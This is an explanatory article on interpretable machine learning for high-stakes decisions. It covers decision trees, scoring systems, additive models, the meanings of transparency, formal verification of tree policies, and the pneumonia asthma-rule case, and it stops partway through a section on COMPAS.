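# Interpretable machine learning for high-stakes decisions and inspectability as a safety property

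## What makes a model readable

Interpretable machine learning deals with models that people can read. A model is a rule that turns facts about a case into an output. For example, it might turn a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk of stroke, or a borrower's record into a yes or no on a loan. A computer program works out the rule from past cases with known outcomes, roughly by searching for the rule that would have made the fewest mistakes on them. Some of these rules are short enough to fit on an index card, while others consist of millions of numbers, and no one can tell by looking at those numbers what the rule will do with the next case.

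The difference matters most in high-stakes decisions, where errors seriously harm a person and are hard to undo. The usual examples are medical treatment, parole, credit and welfare benefits. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the field developed for low-stakes work such as recognising handwriting, sorting images on the internet and placing advertisements, where one wrong answer does little harm. In their survey of the field, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues think readability is probably unnecessary for advertising, and for tasks where a person can check and correct the result afterwards, such as tracing the chambers of the heart on a scan. A mistaken parole decision is harder to correct, because the prisoner may have served the extra months before anybody notices.

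### Growing a tree from ten patients

A hypothetical hospital ward has treated ten pneumonia patients. It recorded three facts about each patient on admission, and later whether the patient got worse.

| Patient | Aged 65 or over | Low oxygen | Confused | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no |
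| 5 | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | yes | no | no | no |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no |
| 9 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |

A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, with an answer at the end of each path. The program that builds the tree starts with no questions, so every case gets the same answer. In an example with ten patients, six of whom stayed stable, the best single answer is "stable", which is wrong for the other four.

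Next the program tries each question in turn, gives each resulting group its own majority answer, and counts the remaining mistakes. Splitting by age still leaves four. Three of the six older patients got worse, so either answer for that group is wrong three times, and one of the four younger patients also got worse. Splitting by confusion also leaves four. Splitting by oxygen leaves three, two among the five patients with low oxygen and one among the five with normal oxygen, so the program uses oxygen as the first question.

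The program then repeats the exercise inside each group, ignoring the other. Among the low-oxygen patients, age now separates the outcomes perfectly, since the three older patients got worse and the two younger ones did not. Among the patients with normal oxygen one mistake is left, patient 9. A question about confusion would remove it, but only by creating a branch that rests on a single person. Programs commonly carry a rule against that, for instance a minimum of two patients per branch, and with such a rule the growing stops here:

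- Low oxygen?
  - No: stable
  - Yes: aged 65 or over?
    - Yes: gets worse
    - No: stable

The tree has two questions and three leaves (the end points that hold the answers), and it makes one mistake in ten predictions. A reader can see everything it will do. It flags only older patients with low oxygen, and confusion does not affect the result. Unless somebody prints the numbers, the reader cannot see how many patients each leaf is based on. The tree also does not show why the older patients got worse.

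Many real programs score a question by how mixed it leaves the groups instead of counting mistakes, and they try many cut-off points for an input such as age. Most share this program's weakness of being greedy, which means they take the best question available at each step and never go back to fix a bad choice. In their survey, Rudin and colleagues illustrate this weakness on a standard test problem. They compare a 16-leaf tree from CART, a greedy method published in 1984, with a 9-leaf tree from GOSDT, a newer method that searches over whole trees for the best balance of accuracy and size. The CART tree got 69.44% of new cases right, and the smaller tree got 73.15%. So some of the size that makes a tree hard to read comes from how the program grew it, not from the problem.

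### The same ward, three other models

A scoring system adds a few whole-number points and uses the total to give an answer. For the ward, a doctor might write a card with 2 points for low oxygen, 2 for age 65 or over, 1 for confusion, and a warning at 4 or more. The card gives the same answer as the tree for every possible patient. The point for confusion never changes whether a patient gets a warning, though someone glancing at the card would think it could. Even with only three lines, a reader can understand each one and still miss how they work together.

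A program that builds such cards can penalise idle lines. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes the aim as a sum to minimise:

share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model

Here size is the number of lines, or of leaves in a tree, and λ is the penalty for each additional one. With λ at 0.01, a line stays only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. The confusion line removes none, so it is dropped. Restricting the points to whole numbers is the hard part. Rounding the weights of an ordinary formula can ruin it. For example, weights such as 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25 become 5, 6, 0, 0 and 0, which removes many small contributions that mattered jointly. Specialised programs search over whole numbers directly instead.

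A readable model can be simple enough to use without a computer. A sleep apnoea score that Rudin and colleagues reproduce gives 4 points for age 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more for at least 40, and subtracts 6 for women. Patients who score above 1 go for a test. A slim woman of 62 without hypertension scores −2. If she develops hypertension, her score rises to 2, and any doctor can see why the advice changed.

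An additive model replaces the points with curves, one per input. With age in years and oxygen as a percentage, the ward's version would be

log-odds of getting worse = b + f₁(age) + f₂(oxygen) + f₃(confusion)

where b is a constant, the program learns each f from the data, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of getting worse divided by the chance of not getting worse. If every f is a straight line, the model is logistic regression, a standard tool of medical statistics. Ten patients are far too few to fit curves, but with some thousands the hospital could plot f₁ and see at what age the risk starts to climb. To let low oxygen count for more in the old than in the young, the program can add a further term for the pair, which a reader sees as a coloured map.

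The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an additive model of this kind. Its training program cycles through the inputs, fits a very small tree on each one alone to the remaining errors, and adds the result to that input's running total. After many rounds, the trees for an input such as age add up to one stepped curve. The program averages over many resamples of the data, and a separate procedure picks which pairs of inputs to include. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, call models of this form "functionally transparent" because a reader can see exactly what each term contributes. They include no terms beyond pairs because terms with three or more inputs need abstract pictures.

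The weights in a logistic model measure changes in log-odds, so the same weight can change the probability by different amounts. For example, a weight of 1.61 multiplies the odds by five for each one-unit increase in the input, which raises a 10% risk to about 36% and a 25% risk to about 63%. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can cope with this. They showed 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JP Morgan the weights of logistic models with two inputs and asked how far the output would move when one input changed. The most common response was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. Most answers were right for versions of the same models that add up probabilities directly.

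The last model is a neural network. A tiny one for the ward's three inputs might have a middle layer of three units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, turns a negative total into zero and passes the result on. A final unit combines the three results into a probability. The hospital could print all 16 weights and constants on the same index card as the tree. But no single number gives the effect of age, because that effect depends on which units are at zero, which in turn depends on oxygen and confusion. A reader who works through the arithmetic for one patient may therefore learn little about the next.

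*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) made much the same comparison with 1,000 people online. Each participant used worksheets to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network by hand, then predicted each model's output after a small change to the input. The networks had a middle layer of three units. The analysis covers the 930 participants who passed an attention check and reported making a full effort. Guessing would give 50% in either of the first two columns.

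| Model | Ran it correctly | Right after a small change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Most people in the field would expect this ranking. It is less reassuring that nearly a quarter of these volunteers misread a tree, though the inputs were meaningless letters, and a nurse reading about oxygen might do better. The networks also required far more arithmetic than the trees, and some people needed over half an hour, so the experiment cannot separate the difficulty of networks from the difficulty of long calculations.

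### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. Rudin stresses that the right kind of simplicity depends on the subject. Using few inputs and few terms suits a table of patient data but makes no sense for photographs, where a readable model might instead compare parts of the picture with parts of known examples.

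A black box is a model whose workings are too complicated to follow or are kept secret. Outsiders know which inputs a complicated but public model uses and can study its parts, but they may be unable even to test a simple but secret model on a case and see its output.

A post-hoc explanation uses a second method to account for a black box's output afterwards. For the ward's network, another program might look at many outputs and report that the network flags older patients with low oxygen. That report could be wrong for one patient in ten, because it describes the outputs and not the computation behind them. Rudin thinks, as her title suggests, that high-stakes decisions should not rest on such explanations.

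### Three senses of transparency

Researchers often call trees and linear formulas interpretable without defining the term. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that it covers several ideas, and distinguished three kinds of model transparency.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take a case and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own meaning, as "low oxygen" does. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a single best solution, even on unseen data, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Lipton notes that the proof for linear models gives some confidence when a model is retrained automatically on new data.

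The ward's tree does well on simulatability and decomposability. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on the definition. Côté and Côté require an optimal and unique solution, and the greedy procedure, though anyone can follow it, does not guarantee the best tree. Others use the term more loosely. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines it as having a path from input to output that is open to scrutiny, which would arguably include a neural network with published weights.

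*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges the three as nested levels, so that a model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This works if simulating a model means thinking it through with understanding. But if it means getting the right output with pencil and paper, which is what Slack and colleagues measured, the nesting fails for some awkward models.

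### Hard cases

A decision tree with 5,000 leaves contains 4,999 questions, but if the tree is evenly balanced, any one patient faces only 12 or 13 of them, and a nurse could follow that path in a couple of minutes. An auditor who wants to know what the tree does to patients in general has to read all of it. At ten seconds a leaf, that takes nearly 14 hours, and the auditor must remember the early leaves while reading the late ones. Lipton therefore divides simulatability into the size of the whole model and the length of a single run. A short run can be useful even when the whole model is large. Rudin describes a lender whose model holds hundreds of grounds for refusal, any one of which suffices. A refused applicant needs to see only the one that applied, which is the true reason, though a regulator still has to read them all.

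A single path through a tree can also be too long to follow. Psychologists estimate that a person can keep about five to nine items in mind. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) compares trees limited to 4 questions per path with trees allowed up to 20. The deeper trees were less accurate, and their explanations were well above that range. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people's accuracy on trees fell as the number of steps rose. But Slack and colleagues also cite earlier studies of rule sets by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in all, in which more complicated rules slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy. Even so, a tree with 5,000 leaves would be harder to audit than the ward's 16-number network. Lipton also notes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

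A short linear formula can be hard to interpret if nobody can name its inputs. A hospital might compress 200 laboratory readings into a handful of blended quantities and predict risk as 0.8 times component 3 minus 1.3 times component 7. The formula is simulatable because a person can easily compute it, and it is algorithmically transparent if the learning procedure is well understood. But it fails decomposability, because a doctor who doesn't know what component 7 is can't judge whether its minus sign is sensible. Familiar names only partly solve this problem. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who takes the sign at face value will misread the model, even if every input has a plain English label.

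Even a simple model is unreadable to people who can't see its formula. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed it from questionnaires, without any standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The company keeps it secret, so it is a black box to the defendant. A defence lawyer would need the formula to check the arithmetic behind a client's score or argue about what a corrected entry would change. Secrecy also gives vendors a reason to add complexity, since outsiders could reconstruct a very short formula from its outputs.

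Readability also depends on the reader. In the user study behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to lay people, one participant called the decision tree "the most logical one". Several others struggled with a tree of two inputs and two layers, and one expected trouble explaining it to family. Part of the remedy was in the display rather than the model, since one participant asked only for a mark showing which branch applied to the house in question. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, left open how much of a system's transparency comes from the system and how much from its interface.

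For these reasons, a more useful concept is inspectability, the degree to which a given reader, with given time and access, can find out from a model itself what it will do and why. A model's family provides only a reasonable first guess at its inspectability. Recent theory has moved in the same direction. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats a model as interpretable only "for" a target reader, though it leaves open the exact conditions. The 5,000-leaf tree is therefore highly inspectable for a nurse with one patient and two minutes, barely inspectable for an auditor with an afternoon, and not inspectable for a patient whose hospital keeps it secret.

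## Why being open to inspection counts as a safety property

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test with ten real applicants whom a panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

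It may be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network reached its decisions, whereas an auditor inspecting a decision tree may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in very poor areas. Where more black applicants than white ones come from such areas, using addresses partly has the same effect as using race.

The example supports a more modest claim than it first appears to. The ten applicants had already shown that something was wrong, and anyone who can submit applications could run that test on any model. Reading the tree reveals the cause, which the bank needs to fix the model and the applicant needs for the lawsuit. The auditor also has to know that an old address can be a stand-in for race, since it isn't labeled as one in the tree. Reading the tree would have done far more good before the bank refused its first applicant.

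### The argument in five premises

The case for using readable models in decisions like this one depends on five premises:

1. Reading a model reveals faults that matter.
2. Explaining an unreadable model afterwards, or testing it, does not give the same assurance.
3. A readable model gives up little accuracy.
4. People who can read a model do check it.
5. The model in use is the one they checked.

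If all five claims are true, a bank that uses a black box for mortgages is running a risk it could easily avoid. If any one is false, the bank has a reply. It could say that the fault would not have shown up in a decision tree, that thorough testing would have found it just as well, or that a more accurate network turns away fewer people who would have repaid. It could also admit that it had a readable tree but nobody inspected it, or that it has refitted the tree every month since the auditor approved it in January.

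These are different kinds of claim. A theorem about trees might help with the second premise, but it can't show that a busy loan officer looks at the screen. Each premise can also hold only partially, and the shortfalls compound. Suppose a careful reader would spot a given fault 80% of the time, someone does the reading 80% of the time, and 80% of decisions come from the version they read. If these are independent, reading protects only about half of the decisions (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

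### What tests leave out

Engineers were asking for more than tests long before banks had machine learning. MIRI collected some of their statements in a 2013 article. Nusser wrote in 2009 that people in safety-related fields distrust neural networks even when they are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will do well on every possible combination of inputs. Nusser wanted designs that experts in the field could validate, partly because wrong decisions there often can't be corrected. Whitby similarly complained in 1996 that we can test a neural network on a number of cases and know that it works, but typically can't know exactly how. In 1977, Boden wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that control would stay in human hands. None of them thought tests were useless. MIRI's summary is that tests give some confidence, and that a transparent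 design makes further methods available.

Some arithmetic shows what the further methods gain. Suppose the bank's form has 30 yes-or-no questions. The number of different applicants the model could meet is

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

or about 1.07 billion. A tree of depth three, in which no path has more than three questions, has at most 2³ = 8 paths. It contains at most seven questions, so at least 23 of the 30 items on the form cannot affect the result. Each full-length path settles 2²⁷ cases, about 134 million, at once. An auditor who reads eight lines has covered everybody.

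A computer running a million cases a second could get through all 1.07 billion in about 18 minutes, even on a black box, but somebody would still have to know which answers were wrong. A path in a tree shows the reasons for a decision, so an auditor can object to refusing people because of a former address without knowing the right answer for each of the 134 million possible applicants on that path. The number of possible cases also grows quickly as questions are added. With 60 questions, the same computer would need about 36,500 years, while a tree of depth three would still have at most eight paths. If the form asks for an exact income, there may be no practical way to list the cases at all.

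Testers check only a sample of cases, and a sample can miss rare faults. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in one case in a thousand, the chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is 37%. For a fault in one case in a million, the chance with the same number of tests is 99.9%.

The comparison slightly favors trees because it uses a very small one. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million paths. MIRI also raised this doubt, asking whether a logical system that is easy to follow with 200 rules would still be easy to follow with 100,000.

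### Letting a computer read the paths

When a decision tree is too big for a person to check, a computer can check its paths instead. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Chip makers have used it heavily, especially since a processor flaw cost Intel $500 million.

The method suits trees because each path is a list of conditions, such as "debt payments above 40% of income" and "savings below $5,000", so the applicants who end up at a given leaf form a box. The boxes don't overlap, and together they cover every possible applicant. Suppose the bank's model must never approve anyone whose debt payments exceed 60% of income. The checking program tests whether the box for each "approve" leaf contains any such applicants. If none does, the rule holds for everyone, including applicants unlike any in the data. The work grows with the number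 of leaves. For a neural network, a checker may have to consider which units are at zero, and 100 units allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The network's boundaries also slant, because they depend on several inputs at once.

In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) checked decision trees that control the heating in a simulated office building against a set of rules and corrected the leaves that broke them. One rule was that when a room is too cold, the controller must set the thermostat above the current temperature. In the tree for Tucson, 88 of the 1,646 leaves broke this rule, and the researchers replaced the setting in each with the middle of the comfort range. None of the 599 leaves in the tree for Pittsburgh broke it. The researchers could not give the same guarantee that a comfortable room would stay comfortable, because that depends on the weather and on who is in the building.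 They used sampling to estimate the probability instead, and it was about 95%.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) is the best-known early work on such checks. It presents VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that already performs a task well. VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in each situation, and trains a new tree on all the records so far, giving more weight to situations where a mistake would be serious.

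One of these trees, with 31 nodes, played perfectly in tests on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play. The researchers then wrote the tree and the physics of the game as one set of linear inequalities and used a solver to search for starting positions that would lose. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The researchers examined that case, found a region where the tree made a clearly bad move, and added a question at the top of the tree to correct it. A second check proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

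This is close to an ideal case for the first two premises, since a faulty model had passed its tests and people could repair it once they knew where to look. But the neural network did not lose from that starting position, so the fault may have come from the copying. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

They also timed how long it took, on the full Atari game, to compute how far a situation could change before the model chose a different move. Their 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds per situation. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of a model's form by converting networks into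 trees that compute exactly the same function. Verification became up to 21 times faster on one task but only up to twice as fast on another.

### What a proof covers

Bastani and colleagues also proved that a tree would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, but only for the first ten steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) returned to this task with a verifier that can check a tree over more steps. They tested three trees trained with VIPER and three trained with a newer method, all of which had nearly perfect test scores. All six passed the check at ten steps, but none passed at 200, and the proof for one stopped at 27.

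A tree without a proof may still be safe. The verifier sometimes ran out of memory, and it can raise false alarms because it slightly overestimates the range of situations a tree can reach. For two of the VIPER trees, though, the researchers found starting positions that did lead to failure. The ten-step result was correct but did not cover these failures. For one of the two trees, only 12 of 100 million sampled starts led to failure, so a thousand test runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

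König and colleagues then used the failing regions as starting points for further training. The average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, although the trees' average test score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On an easier problem, in which a car must build up speed to leave a valley, 53 of 60 attempts produced a proof for all 200 steps.

Such proofs need an exact model of the surroundings. Physics provides one for balancing a pole on a cart, but no equation predicts what a borrower will do after being refused a mortgage. In high-stakes decisions about people, a formal check can therefore establish what the model will output but not what will happen after the decision.

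Formal verification also needs someone to write down the right rule. MIRI quotes Fox, who warned in 1993 that a formal guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards. In the bank's case, an obvious rule to verify is that changing an applicant's race never changes the answer. The bank's tree would pass because race is not an input. To catch the fault, someone must already suspect that the problem lies in the addresses. Even with a good rule, ordinary verification shows only whether any case breaks it, not how many do. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) takes up this gap for models that combine many trees, which are common where the data describe individuals.

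Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, offer a way to search for trouble without naming it first. They compare a new model f with a reference model f₀ that experts already trust, and look for the case where the two differ most:

largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

Here D measures the difference between two outputs, and C is the set of all cases the model might meet, however unlikely. To find the largest gap between two trees, a computer only has to compare pairs of leaves whose boxes overlap, which is at most 64 pairs if each tree has eight leaves. For two additive models that predict a plain number, it can find the largest gap for each input separately and add the results. For a general black box, it can only query the model and search.

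Wei and colleagues tried this on American mortgage data, comparing a candidate model, an explainable boosting machine, with a reference decision tree that, in their scenario, experts had judged sensible and safe. The candidate's predictions were most favourable, relative to the tree's, for applicants whose debt-to-income ratio was above 52%, because it gave a lot of weight to their preapproval requests. An expert might well prefer the tree's predictions for these applicants. Where the candidate's predictions were much less favourable, it was separating weak applicants from stronger ones to whom the tree gave the same 65% chance, and an expert might prefer the candidate. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large difference as a reason to investigate whether there is a danger.

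A computer may be able to check a model that no person can read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about VIPER's deeper trees, whose calculations people cannot work through themselves. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), a computer checks trees of 1,800 to 4,200 nodes, and people read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. The guarantee applies to an abstraction of the neural networks and not directly to the networks themselves, so anyone who deploys them is again relying on a copy.

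### Two meanings of "safety property"

Computer scientists define a safety property strictly. Lamport (1977) introduced it in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* as a property "which states that something will not happen". One of his examples is that a program never puts a message into a full buffer. He contrasted it with a liveness property, which states that something must happen, for instance that the program eventually finishes.

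Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. A program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set. The property is a safety property if every run outside the set goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which nothing can put it right. In symbols, P is a safety property if

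whenever σ is not in P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is not in P for any β

where σ is a run, σᵢ is its first i states and β is any continuation. "The bank never approves a loan above the debt limit" qualifies, since the first such approval breaks the rule for good. "Every applicant eventually gets an answer" does not, since an answer may always still come.

Inspectability is not a safety property in this sense. In Chang and colleagues' conversion, a neural network and a tree compute exactly the same thing, so they produce the same runs and have the same safety properties, although one may be much easier to inspect. Inspectability also varies with the reader, unlike a set of runs. A model can be readable but dangerous, or safe without anybody being able to show it.

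An inspectable design makes it easier to get evidence about whether a safety property holds. People who call inspectability a safety property must be using the term more loosely, to mean roughly a design feature that makes harm less likely. Inspectability does that only if someone collects the evidence and acts on it.

### Is a readable model inherently safe?

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty when the possible outcomes are bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected harm when the odds are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example when nobody can tell whether past patients resemble future ones. Ordinary training reduces risk by lowering average error, but it does little about epistemic uncertainty. Varshney thinks this matters most in diagnosis, lending and sentencing,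 where mistakes are grave and the data often leave such uncertainty.

Engineers can make something safer in four broad ways: removing the hazard, building in a safety margin, making failures harmless, or adding procedures such as audits, training and warning signs. Removing the hazard is known as inherently safe design, and the standard example is filling an airship with something other than hydrogen. Varshney puts interpretable models in this category. Complex models can pick up quirks in the data that will not hold in use, whereas a person examining a readable model can notice and remove them. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that a post-hoc explanation does not qualify as inherently safe design because it is not the rule that makes the predictions.

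The airship is a poor analogy for the bank's decision tree. The gas in an airship without hydrogen cannot catch fire, whether or not anyone inspects it, but the tree keeps refusing people because of their old addresses until somebody reads it, recognises the problem and deletes the question. Reading the tree in this way is an audit, which Varshney lists as a procedure. An unread tree also doesn't reduce anyone's epistemic uncertainty, because nobody has learned anything from it.

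In Varshney's defence, a simple form does rule out some behaviour by itself. A tree of depth three can give only the eight answers stored in its leaves, so an unusual applicant cannot get an absurd figure far outside them. An additive model without pair terms cannot contain a hidden rule for one odd combination of facts. These limits hold even if nobody inspects the model. But they do not exclude the bank's hazard, because a tree of depth three can still include a question about addresses.

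The better defence is that deleting the question removes the hazard from that model, so no one needs to keep watch over it, although other inputs might still stand in for race. In that case the inherently safe object is the edited tree. The readable form made the edit possible, but the next retraining could put the question back.

Varshney's classification is therefore too generous, though the point about post-hoc explanations still holds. Wei and colleagues, who include Varshney, later made the more cautious claim that readable structure makes a safety assessment easier, which is much closer to what the evidence supports.

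### Four uses of inspection

How much harm an inspection can prevent depends on when it happens and who does it.

Before deployment, the person inspecting a model is usually an expert who has some time and needs to see the whole model. Wei and colleagues describe engineers in semiconductor factories who let a decision tree make automatic predictions only if the pressures, gas flows and temperatures it relies on make sense for the process. Inspection at this stage is the only kind that can stop a fault before it affects anyone, but it is also the hardest, because the inspector does not yet know what to look for.

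A loan officer or a nurse has only a few minutes when making a decision, and needs to see only the model's path to its decision in that one case. This is enough to catch a mistyped income, or to notice that a refusal depended on where the applicant lived as a child. But it is a poor way to find discrimination, because each refusal may look defensible by itself and the officer does not see matched applicants side by side.

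An auditor who investigates after a failure is too late to prevent the harm, but can start from the complaint. In the bank's case, the matched applicants have already narrowed the search. The auditor needs the version of the model that made the decision, because if the bank has retrained it since then, the current tree may have no question about addresses. Black applicants' approval rate could have fallen steadily because the model kept changing or because it stayed the same while the applicants changed. Without saved versions, the auditor would struggle to tell which.

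A person affected by a decision needs to be allowed to see the reason for it, in words they can follow. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe the frustration of someone whose application seems excellent but whom every bank refuses, when nobody can find out why, even in principle. They also want models to be predictable and hard to manipulate when they judge people. An applicant who can see how the model reached its decision may know something that no auditor would, such as that the address on file belongs to a relative. But applicants see only their own results. The one who sued the bank could have disputed the address, but would still have needed other people's results to show that the model treated black and white applicants differently.

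## Which faults reading a model reveals and which it misses

The best-known fault found by reading a model is a rule about asthma. It comes from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care cost on average 18 to 28 times as much as home care, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005).

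### The asthma rule

The project's first dataset covers 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts picked 46 facts about each patient, including age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression, a set of if-then rules and a neural network with about 600 weights.

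A doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know how many of the patients a model expects to survive will die. Of the 30% of test patients that each model rated safest, about 1,300 people, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other for every share of patients from 10% to 60%. The neural network had a clearer lead on a second, smaller dataset.

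The team still decided against using the networks on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. On one of the datasets, the program that learned if-then rules had found that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using such a model to decide who goes home would have made asthma a reason to send patients home, without the care that had lowered their risk.

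An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed this fault. The test patients came from the same hospitals and got the same care, so the rule held for them too. Deleting it would probably have lowered the model's score a little.

The researchers knew in general terms that their data might mislead them. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their work assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who built the rule-based models, stated the same assumption in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The asthma rule identified a specific group for whom the assumption was false. Neither paper mentions the rule, so the story depends on what Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his co-authors wrote two decades later. The rule sets in the 1997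 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules, so a reader could have found a bad rule, but it would not have been obvious.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same link between asthma and lower risk. They could have repaired it, for instance by dropping the asthma input or by retraining without asthmatics. But they worried because they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma link too, but they only had to change one weight to correct it.

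This is the strongest evidence for the first premise, though the pregnancy example fits it less well than it seems to. Pregnancy was not among the 46 inputs in the first dataset, so a readable model fitted to those data would have had no line about it. Any effect of pregnancy could have appeared only through age and sex.

### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with an additive model, an early form of the explainable boosting machine. It had 46 curves, one for each input, and 10 terms for pairs of inputs. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. The additive model scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many trees. It learned the asthma pattern again, this time as a separate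 graph that a doctor could delete or redraw.

The edit is simple because the model adds up log-odds. A patient of average risk in these data has a total of about −2.2, which is a 10% chance of death. If the asthma term subtracts a hypothetical 0.3, the total becomes −2.5 and the risk 7.6%. Deleting the term brings the risk back to 10%, and redrawing it to add 0.3 makes it 13%. Neither edit changes the other 55 terms. However, Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without the asthma input changes the remaining curves wherever inputs are correlated. Wheezing, for example, might take over part of asthma's effect.

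The other graphs showed more suspect patterns. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody on the original project had noticed either pattern. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the database had stored every normal or missing value as zero. As a result, 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A note under the list of variables in the 1997 paper had already mentioned this, but the later team noticed it because of the curve.

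A reader can sometimes see that a curve is odd without being able to tell whether it is wrong. On one such curve, risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be noise. Caruana and colleagues say that choosing between such explanations requires more data.

The asthma rule was also easy to recognise as a fault because its direction was wrong. If asthma tripled the odds of death for patients at home and intensive care reduced that to 1.1 times the odds, the model would show asthma raising the risk only slightly. A doctor would probably find that sensible, but relying on the model would still mean sending home people who belonged in hospital.

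A model's size also affects which faults reading it reveals. In the same paper, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days has over 4,000 terms. Rather than go through them all, Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk most. This is a good way to explain a high score but a poor way to find another fault like the asthma rule, because a term that wrongly lowers the risk comes at the bottom of such a list.

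### One wrong answer in a parole file

Some faults lie in the facts entered about a person. COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting rearrest, depends on such entries. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) names nine states where judges receive the results of such risk assessments at sentencing. Yet short published rule lists predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

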